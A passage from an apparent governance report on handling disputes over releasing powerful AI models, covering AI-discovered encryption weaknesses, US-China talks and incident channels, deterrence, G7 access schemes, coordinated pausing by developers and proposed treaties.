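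These deadlines work because one company can usually remove the danger by changing its own product. When a model can find flaws in thousands of products, there is no single company to pressure, and 90 days would be far too short to prepare for a new pathogen. But a developer could borrow parts of the procedure. It could announce a release date when it gives its evidence to the government, apply the same notice period to all its models and say in advance what would justify a short extension. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a rough version of this, although two weeks is too short for most repairs.

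### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects bank transactions and private messages with mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard to solve in a reasonable time. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, according to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The newer "post-quantum" standards are not affected, because they use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers.

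The private talks had been going on since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. It also reports that the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The statement of 5 December neither confirms nor denies this.

Neither company threatened to publish its methods. Anthropic withheld its findings about encryption people already use, and the other results it had published posed much less danger to systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected working systems. On 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods. The attack would need far more quantum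 computing power than is available.

#### A warning without details

These findings had no public deadline, but officials could not wait indefinitely to warn people, because replacing encryption takes years. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work from the companies. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. VandeHei reports that this came sooner than even the companies had expected.

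On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two messages are compatible, because an operator may need to start a slow job urgently even when no attack is imminent. But the agencies did not say which algorithms were affected or how badly they were weakened, and many people assumed the worst. Bitcoin fell sharply, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes fears that banks and much of the internet would be exposed within days or weeks.

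Experts also tried to work out what the government was hiding, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of their guesses. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the wording that the attack probably needed no quantum computer and that its most likely target was a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that both of the main older types were affected. Valsorda's inference remains unconfirmed, but a hostile intelligence service could have made the same one.

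As with the lawsuit in 1979, the government's action gave other people a reason to look. This was probably unavoidable, since people rarely replace an encryption system without being told to, but officials could have agreed the wording with the companies first. They seem to have learned this within days, because the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements on 5 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes these as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier confusion.

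#### What Britain was told

The United States briefed Britain through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery and why it was secret to the NSA. The British prime minister's office also backed the American assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

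This was better treatment than Britain had received in June, when it lost Fable 5 without notice. It also helped Washington, because an ally with its own experts could vouch for a warning that included no evidence. But Britain had no visible say over what to disclose.

Britain also kept its timetable for moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a matter for governments, not criminals, which may explain some of that difference. The companies also have fewer old systems to replace than a government does.

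#### The reported pause

Accounts conflict on what happened to the research itself. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The request came some weeks before the public warnings, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request from the administration but says it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

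Reuters' sources were more definite, saying that Anthropic had put such work on hold in October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Several news organisations described a request or a halt, so the agency probably did ask for something, though perhaps more softly than the reports suggest. The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause.

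The NSA is now considering lasting rules. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency may require security clearances for this work and a first look at the findings. Another proposal would limit commercial use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

A first look would burden the companies little, since they have already offered one. Security clearances would be much more disruptive, because the US government normally gives them only to citizens, and in June Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees from two models. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that companies and independent experts insist research controls would harm national security.

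The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) makes a version of that case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten working systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, also have an interest in avoiding restrictions.

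The circumstances of the discovery support her argument. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could too, and a long American pause would leave foreign researchers free to find them first. Her argument is weaker against a pause of a few weeks. Pausing while a company tightens its security reduces what a thief could take, and it does defenders little harm if they already know which systems to replace. The companies still have to guard the discoveries they have made, because a pause only prevents further ones.

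#### How far this resembles a model release

Nobody can withdraw a mathematical method or a set of model weights after publication, but a method is much smaller. A thief would need to move more than a terabyte of data to steal Kimi K3, but could perhaps steal the main idea of an attack by memorizing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had two things to withhold, the findings and the models that produced them. If either company sold unrestricted access to such a model, or published its weights, users could rediscover the weaknesses without seeing the secret method. Both companies are therefore strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models. An agreement that covered only publication of the findings would not prevent users from rediscovering the weaknesses with the models.

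Other developers may soon reach the same capability. The companies have not revealed when they made the discoveries. If it was August 2026, and open-weight models trail in this kind of mathematics by the four to seven months estimated for hacking, an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses between December 2026 and March 2027. Mathematical skill may spread at a different rate, and an outsider would not know exactly where to look. Still, the companies' plan to finish their own move by mid-2027 looks sensible on these figures, and a plan that runs to 2030 depends on a good deal of luck.

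The developers in this case cooperated from the start, so it offers little guidance on dealing with a developer that refuses. There may be more cases like it, since VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly. If that is right, the publicly known disputes from 2026 are an unrepresentative sample, because disputes that are settled quietly seldom make the news.

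### How long restraint lasted

In all of these disputes, restraint held only while everyone who had the knowledge was willing, or legally bound, to wait. The 1979 injunction became useless the day an outsider's account appeared in print. The H5N1 papers are weaker evidence because they were published by agreement before anyone else had published the details. But officials had to persuade only two research teams and two journals, all of them willing to talk. The restraint of December 2026 has been public for less than a week, since the joint statement, and nobody has yet tested it by publishing the same methods.

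The governments used the time very differently. In 1979 the US government spent six months defending a secret and had nothing it could fix in the meantime. During the H5N1 delay, officials reviewed laboratory safety and wrote rules for future experiments. The 2026 delay gives organisations time to replace the affected encryption, and those that have done so will be protected even if somebody publishes the attack.

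## What the United States and China have agreed, and what is proposed between them

American and Chinese companies make nearly all frontier models, so neither government can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long by restraining only its own developers. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had not agreed on any limits on what developers may release.

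### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second meeting followed. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society regards both delegations as generalists with neither technical skill in frontier models nor authority over them. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy but neither ran an agency that could test a model or stop its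 release. A more technical Chinese team might have kept the talks on AI risks, but the two sides still could not have settled anything about a particular model.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's, so the two governments only had to negotiate the announcement. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

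Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the subject. No Chinese organisation got the model through Project Glasswing, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue. China presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted that the United States issued no matching statement.

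Relations over AI then worsened. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in the talks, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

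### The September statements

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the AI part of these talks as the first such dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Geneva is therefore no longer the two countries' only official meeting on AI, but the new dialogue depends on trade talks that could break down over tariffs or rare earths.

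Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government instead published its own statement (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both announced a communication channel, for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

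"Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference matters only if officials do not treat the two names as synonyms. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid giving a warning could argue that a particular model did not qualify.

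Neither government defined what counts as an incident, named an office to handle one or gave a date for opening the channel. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. The passages on AI do not cover model releases.

China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could help if one side mistook a criminal's AI-assisted attack for an attack by the other side. It would do little about a planned release, because the armed forces do not decide when a company releases a model.

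### November: Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is probably the closest either government has come to putting model releases on the agenda. But exchanging testing methods would not oblige anyone to test a model or delay one that did badly.

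The incident channel was only planned at that point. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that either government could use it to alert the other to a serious incident "involving its models", which seems to mean the models of the country giving the warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering only "major" military operations. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

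The presidents also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrails are probably modest, because Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). So China is asking for common rules that the United States resists, even though Chinese developers publish the most capable open-weight models.

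The table below gives the position in early December 2026.

| Subject | First announced | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear decisions | November 2024 | Joint political statement with no means of checking it |
| AI dialogue | May 2026 | One exchange in September; unclear whether the November one took place |
| Incident channel | September 2026 | Still planned on 11 November |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | September 2026 | The two sides have agreed to sign it |
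| Exchange of methods for testing models | November 2026 | Bessent expects it to happen |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | November 2026 | Bessent's spoken account only |
| Limits on releasing models | Not announced | No agreement |

The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a working channel needs

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up a warning system without first trusting each other. The system would need contact points, categories of incident and emergency procedures. For a model release, the two governments would have to agree on five things.

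If the threshold for giving notice is too low, the important warnings get lost. Suppose developers in the two countries publish 50 notable open-weight models a year, and two are dangerous. A test that catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would produce about seven notices a year, of which about two would deserve attention. A more cautious test that catches every dangerous model but wrongly flags 40% of harmless ones would produce about 21 notices, of which two would deserve attention. The officials receiving them would soon stop treating them as urgent.

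These figures are invented, but the United States and China could avoid much of the judgement involved by following the example of an older agreement. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, whatever its purpose. Washington and Beijing could similarly require notice of any open-weight release of a model that beats the strongest published one on an agreed test of hacking or biology.

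**A named office on each side** would need staff on duty at all hours and a way to reach developers quickly. Lim and Kok note that the current plan gives private companies no role, although the companies hold the model weights and usually know the most about them.

The two countries have failed to use direct lines in past crises. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that China's military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident. A rule might require the recipient to acknowledge a message within six hours and give a proper answer within two days. It should also specify what the sender may do if no answer comes, such as warning other governments.

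Diplomats can pass on a warning that a model is dangerous, but they cannot judge whether the test behind it was sound. Each office needs technical staff who can ask what tools the model had, how many attempts it made and whether its safeguards were on.

**Rules on what stays secret.** A warning that explained how a model attacks a piece of software would give the other government the attack. It should be enough to send the model's name, its release date, the type of danger, and how it compares with models people can already download. Neither government should have to hand over its secret test questions or a company's training methods.

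### Divided responsibilities in Washington and Beijing

Naming an office is hard because, in both countries, different agencies hold the expertise and the authority. Asia Society divides the work into testing models, assessing national security, weighing the effect on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting a decision from top leaders, and finds that no agency in either country does all five.

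Bessent leads the AI dialogue for Washington because it grew out of trade talks that Trump had already assigned to him. Trump listens to him, but he has only a small staff, and the Treasury has not traditionally dealt with AI. The government's testing body, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, has the most experience with frontier models, but its published assessments of Chinese models could make it an awkward partner for Beijing. The NSA has skill and influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the early rounds of such talks. The State Department's arms control bureau would be a natural host for treaty negotiations, but less so for talks about commercial products.

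China's Foreign Ministry represents the country abroad but lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the ministries that manage AI. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services, other ministries run industrial policy and planning, and the security services handle cyber threats. China's best-known safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

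The link with trade may help the two governments deal with releases, because China's Commerce Ministry takes part in the trade talks, runs export controls and held the July meetings with AI companies about limits on their models. It is therefore better placed than the Foreign Ministry to pass on a warning about a release, though Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases.

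Before the talks, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, effectively Xi's chief of staff. He could get a decision quickly, but MacCarthy and Schonander worry that his presence would turn a technical exchange into a political one, so he would need to bring specialists.

### A hypothetical warning: ten days before publication

Suppose a Chinese developer announces that it will publish a model's weights in ten days. American testers try the hosted version and find that it gives a novice substantial help with making a dangerous virus. The US government wants the Chinese government to hold the weights back.

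| Day | What has to happen | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | American officials decide that the result warrants a warning | No answer: there is no agreed threshold, and a planned release may not count as an "incident" |
| 1–2 | The warning reaches someone in Beijing who can act on it | No answer: neither government has announced a responsible office |
| 2–9 | Chinese testers check the American result | Partial: China has capable institutes, but no agreed tests and no body clearly in charge |
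| 9–10 | Beijing decides whether to delay the release | Partial: it can order a delay, but has not promised even to reply |
| 10 | The developer waits or publishes | No answer: the two governments have no agreed standstill |

The plan Bessent described does not quite fit this case. If each country reports incidents involving its own models, Beijing should make the call, but it may see no danger or may already have approved the release. The United States could still use the channel, but nothing in the published statements obliges China to treat an American call as a formal warning.

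The timetable has almost no slack. British and American testers took seven days to assess Kimi K3. If Chinese tests take as long and the warning takes two days to reach the right person, Beijing has one day to decide. If a named office received the warning within hours, Beijing would have nearly three. The governments could gain much more time if a warning that met the threshold triggered a two-week standstill first and the tests followed. A mistaken warning would then delay the developer by two weeks.

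Washington would also have to convince Chinese officials that its warning is true. It cannot send the virus instructions as proof, and they may suspect that it mainly wants to protect American companies from a competitor. The best response is probably to name the type of test and let a Chinese institute repeat it. Chinese testers can ask the developer for a version of the model without safeguards, which American testers could not easily get. China also has its own reason to take the warning seriously, because a virus released by a terrorist would threaten it as much as the United States.

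If an American company were about to publish a model and Beijing warned that it was dangerous, most of the same gaps would exist. Washington would have no general power to block the release and might have to rely on another export letter. Acting against an American company because of a warning from the country's main rival would also be very difficult politically.

The channel would still be useful if the weights came out on day ten. The governments could tell each other about misuse, ask companies that host the model to add filters, and make clear that a particular attack was not their own.

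### Proposals for handling releases

#### Testing before deployment

"Joint testing" can mean anything from comparing methods to letting foreign officials test an unreleased model. Bessent's agenda covers only comparing methods. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to begin at an earlier step, defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

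Access to each other's models is the main obstacle to a more ambitious agreement. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system without using it, but officials in Washington can easily take this argument for an attempt to obtain American technology. Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". China would probably respond similarly if Washington asked to test unreleased Chinese models.

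The two governments could start by testing models that are already public. Testers in both countries can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today, run the same tests separately and compare their scores. If the scores agree, each government has better reason to believe the other's result for a model it cannot examine. This requires no access to anything secret and could begin before the next dispute.

#### Shared limits on dangerous open weights

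Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, see open-weight models as an unusually good subject for cooperation. Anyone can inspect published weights, so neither government has to trust the other's description of them. Both countries want open models to flourish, and a disaster caused by one would turn the public against the rest. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group that could later agree on standards for high-risk models and perhaps on capabilities that developers should never release.

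Governments can inspect published weights, but only after publication, when nobody can withdraw them. Inspection would reveal a broken promise and perhaps discourage another, but it could not prevent the harm from the first. A shared limit therefore still needs tests before release.

Agreement is probably easier to reach on biology than on hacking. Both governments list biological weapons among the dangers of AI, and neither gains when terrorists learn to make them. Asia Society considers biology the most promising area for early technical work, whereas hacking is contentious because the United States accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure. Goldsmith adds in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the two countries could work on common standards for screening laboratories that produce dangerous biological agents. Screening would help even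 if a limit on models failed, because a terrorist with a capable model would still need materials.

Kimmel's poll gives some support to this order. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety dialogues, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. Risks from chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons had high combined scores, as did biosecurity controls on models. But the former officials gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software. Although the sample is tiny and comes mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, the former officials were clearly more pessimistic than the other group.

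MacCarthy and Schonander oppose using the talks to press China on open weights. They argue that Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry, and that Washington would be asking for restrictions it does not impose on its own open models. They propose that the two countries instead work together on making open models safer, which remains an unsolved technical problem. Their objection is strong against a general limit on open weights, but much weaker against a narrow rule that binds both countries and covers only models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

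#### Exchanging warnings

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials would begin by sharing limited information about a few incidents, including ones already in the news, instead of negotiating a detailed list of what each side must disclose. They could discuss incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts many Chinese models.

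Goldsmith suggests that American intelligence agencies should watch online forums for people adapting open models to biology, and should not rule out exchanging what they find with China. Such warnings might be easier to share than evaluations of a commercial model, because they concern criminals rather than either country's companies. Agencies would still have to hide how they learned about a plot, which may leave the recipient with too little information to act on.

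### Sharing information or bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of information, without concessions from either side. Specialists would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce the risks, and each government would then act as it saw fit. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "parallel" action. It can survive a dispute because neither side's precautions depend on the other's, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons shows that it can produce results. Export controls would stay in separate talks, which would rule out trading access to chips for safety commitments.

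Others want the talks to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism through which the governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. The case for such commitments is strongest when the two governments understand a danger equally well and still want different things. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K3 four days after British and American testers released their findings. More information might not have changed the company's decision, because it and its government had good reasons to want the model published anyway.

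Firm commitments also have a poor record. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for AI at this stage. According to China Daily, he cited a lack of data and the two countries' different views of the risks, and considered standards and guidelines more realistic.

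The two positions leave some room for agreement. A promise to answer a warning within two days, or to ask a developer for a two-week standstill, restricts neither country's technology. Both are easy to observe, since the sender knows whether a reply came and everyone can see whether the weights were published. They would also have addressed most of the gaps in the ten-day example. Limits on what developers may publish could wait until the two sides had used the procedure a few times.

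Hawks in Washington object to the talks themselves. According to Kimmel's summary, they argue that China has little incentive to make concessions and benefits from long negotiations that preserve the status quo. This objection is serious for model releases because Chinese developers are currently allowed to publish their models and can keep doing so while talks continue. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, about two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

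The objection is weaker because the United States has not suspended its own measures for the sake of the talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Refusing to talk would not have stopped Moonshot either, because only Beijing could have. Kimmel accepts that both governments may want to appear responsible while doing nothing, but still thinks talks are worthwhile where their interests coincide. American negotiators can limit the harm from delay by setting dates for a few small results, such as naming the two offices by January, and by keeping other measures in place during the talks.

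### If talks fail: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect the two countries to restrain each other through threats if they cannot reach an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

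The argument starts from the fear that one state might build an AI system powerful enough to dominate all other states. Its rivals would try to stop it before that happened. They could spy on the project, secretly sabotage the model's training, attack the data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. A state that expects this has less reason to race ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack.

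Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim retaliates after it. Under MAIM a state has to strike first, on the basis of a guess about how close its rival is to a decisive advantage. Suppose each country's analysts have a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has gone too far. Over ten years, the chance that at least one country makes this mistake is

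$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation treats each year as independent, but even a fairly small error rate becomes dangerous over time. The victim of a mistaken attack might also retaliate against something other than a data centre.

MAIM is even less suited to stopping a release. Sabotage might work against a training run that takes months and fills a data centre, but a developer can easily hide copies of a finished model. Once the weights are public, sabotage cannot undo the release. A developer that feared an attack would also have a reason to publish sooner, before a foreign government could sabotage its computers.

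## Agreements among many states: proposals, checks and exit

The United States and China could together delay most dangerous releases. Other countries still matter because they host the models, depend on them and may soon train their own. Governments, researchers and AI companies' staff have proposed wider agreements, but most would guide AI development over years, while a release dispute must be settled in weeks. None of the proposals could have settled such a dispute in 2026. The two that come closest are a scheme for sharing access among allies and a promise by developers to pause together.

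### The G7's trusted-partner scheme

Within four days of the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied governments were seeking exemptions. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that several delegates raised the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian, France, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The partners could have been countries or companies. A short list of companies would have been easier to license, since Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality.

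The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central banks to keep discussing the risks of frontier models, and the group's cyber experts to share more information, but the summit did not produce a scheme. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave probably the best argument for including allies when she said that "our financial systems are interconnected", as quoted in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). American banks are therefore exposed too if European banks can't find their own flaws.

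At a closed lunch with G7 leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. The proposal led to nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. President Emmanuel Macron said afterwards that the G7 had agreed to build a platform for democracies to set common standards for frontier models. Ministers were to finish the work in September (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*).

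By then Canada had a more ambitious idea, an international "technology stability board" to evaluate AI models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told G7 colleagues on 22 September that he wanted one, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The new board would be based on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments coordinate bank regulation. The Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney used to chair, cannot bind its members and relies on them to put its standards into national law.

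The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. In a statement, the chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and mentioned a high-level group for serious, fast-moving events as one option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Such a group would be useful because a dispute over a model like Mythos would concern digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs, which the G7 currently handles through four different channels.

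The G7 took about eighteen weeks to get from the dinner in Evian to that option, whereas Lutnick had lifted the controls on everyone after eighteen days. Axios reported that the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models. These allies apparently gave Washington something it wanted without getting a promise of access in return.

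A finished scheme could still work quickly, because officials can license a short list of organisations within days. The American government would decide, and a country that rejected its conditions would not get the model. But the scheme would settle only who may use a hosted American model, not whether a developer publishes the model's weights.

### Developers that pause together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a different approach in which each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet an agreed safety standard.

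The paper describes four versions of the pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails the tests. In the fourth version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Only this proposal can take effect as quickly as a release dispute unfolds, because a developer can cancel a launch in an hour. It also addresses the usual reason for refusing to wait, that a rival will launch first. A developer that refuses gets bad publicity under the voluntary version and breaks the law under the legal one.

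One drawback is that a single developer's false alarm halts work at every developer. Suppose six developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 5% chance of failing. There would be an average of 1.2 false alarms a year. In a release dispute, the parties could reduce the disruption by pausing only the release of models with the same capability and letting research continue.

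Competition law is a bigger obstacle. Rivals that agree to keep a product off the market are restricting supply, as cartels do, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse them. A shared auditor helps somewhat, because each company signs a contract with the auditor rather than with its competitors. A legal requirement to pause would largely remove the problem, but the United States has no such law.

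American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a joint project. The department normally takes months to answer, but in 2020 it promised to answer within seven days for projects responding to Covid-19. A similar promise for safety pauses would take little effort. A favorable answer would not protect companies from private lawsuits or foreign regulators, so a pause covering Europe would also need assurances from EU regulators.

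A scheme limited to American developers would last only as long as their lead over Chinese developers. Moonshot might join if the pause also applied to its closed competitors, but it would be hard for the company to agree to report dangerous findings to firms whose government accuses it of copying them.

#### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including senior figures such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Press reports soon put the number above 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes clear that the tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary. The signatories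 did not ask anyone to slow down now.

The signatories mainly worry that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will outrun human control. They also say no company or country can easily slow down alone. OpenAI helped with the wording, and its head, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

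The statement has no trigger, decision-maker or penalty, so it cannot settle a dispute over a particular model. It is useful because each company now knows that many people at its competitors would accept a joint pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. In September, three state lawmakers who had written AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked for something similar, an independently verified pact among companies (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office). That pact would also need an answer to the competition problem.

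### Treaties and international agencies

#### A conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

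The plan's main practical advantage is that several countries already have such institutes. If the treaty were in force, the institutes might reach a decision in weeks. The home government would then probably have to enforce the pause, because the institutes have no police force.

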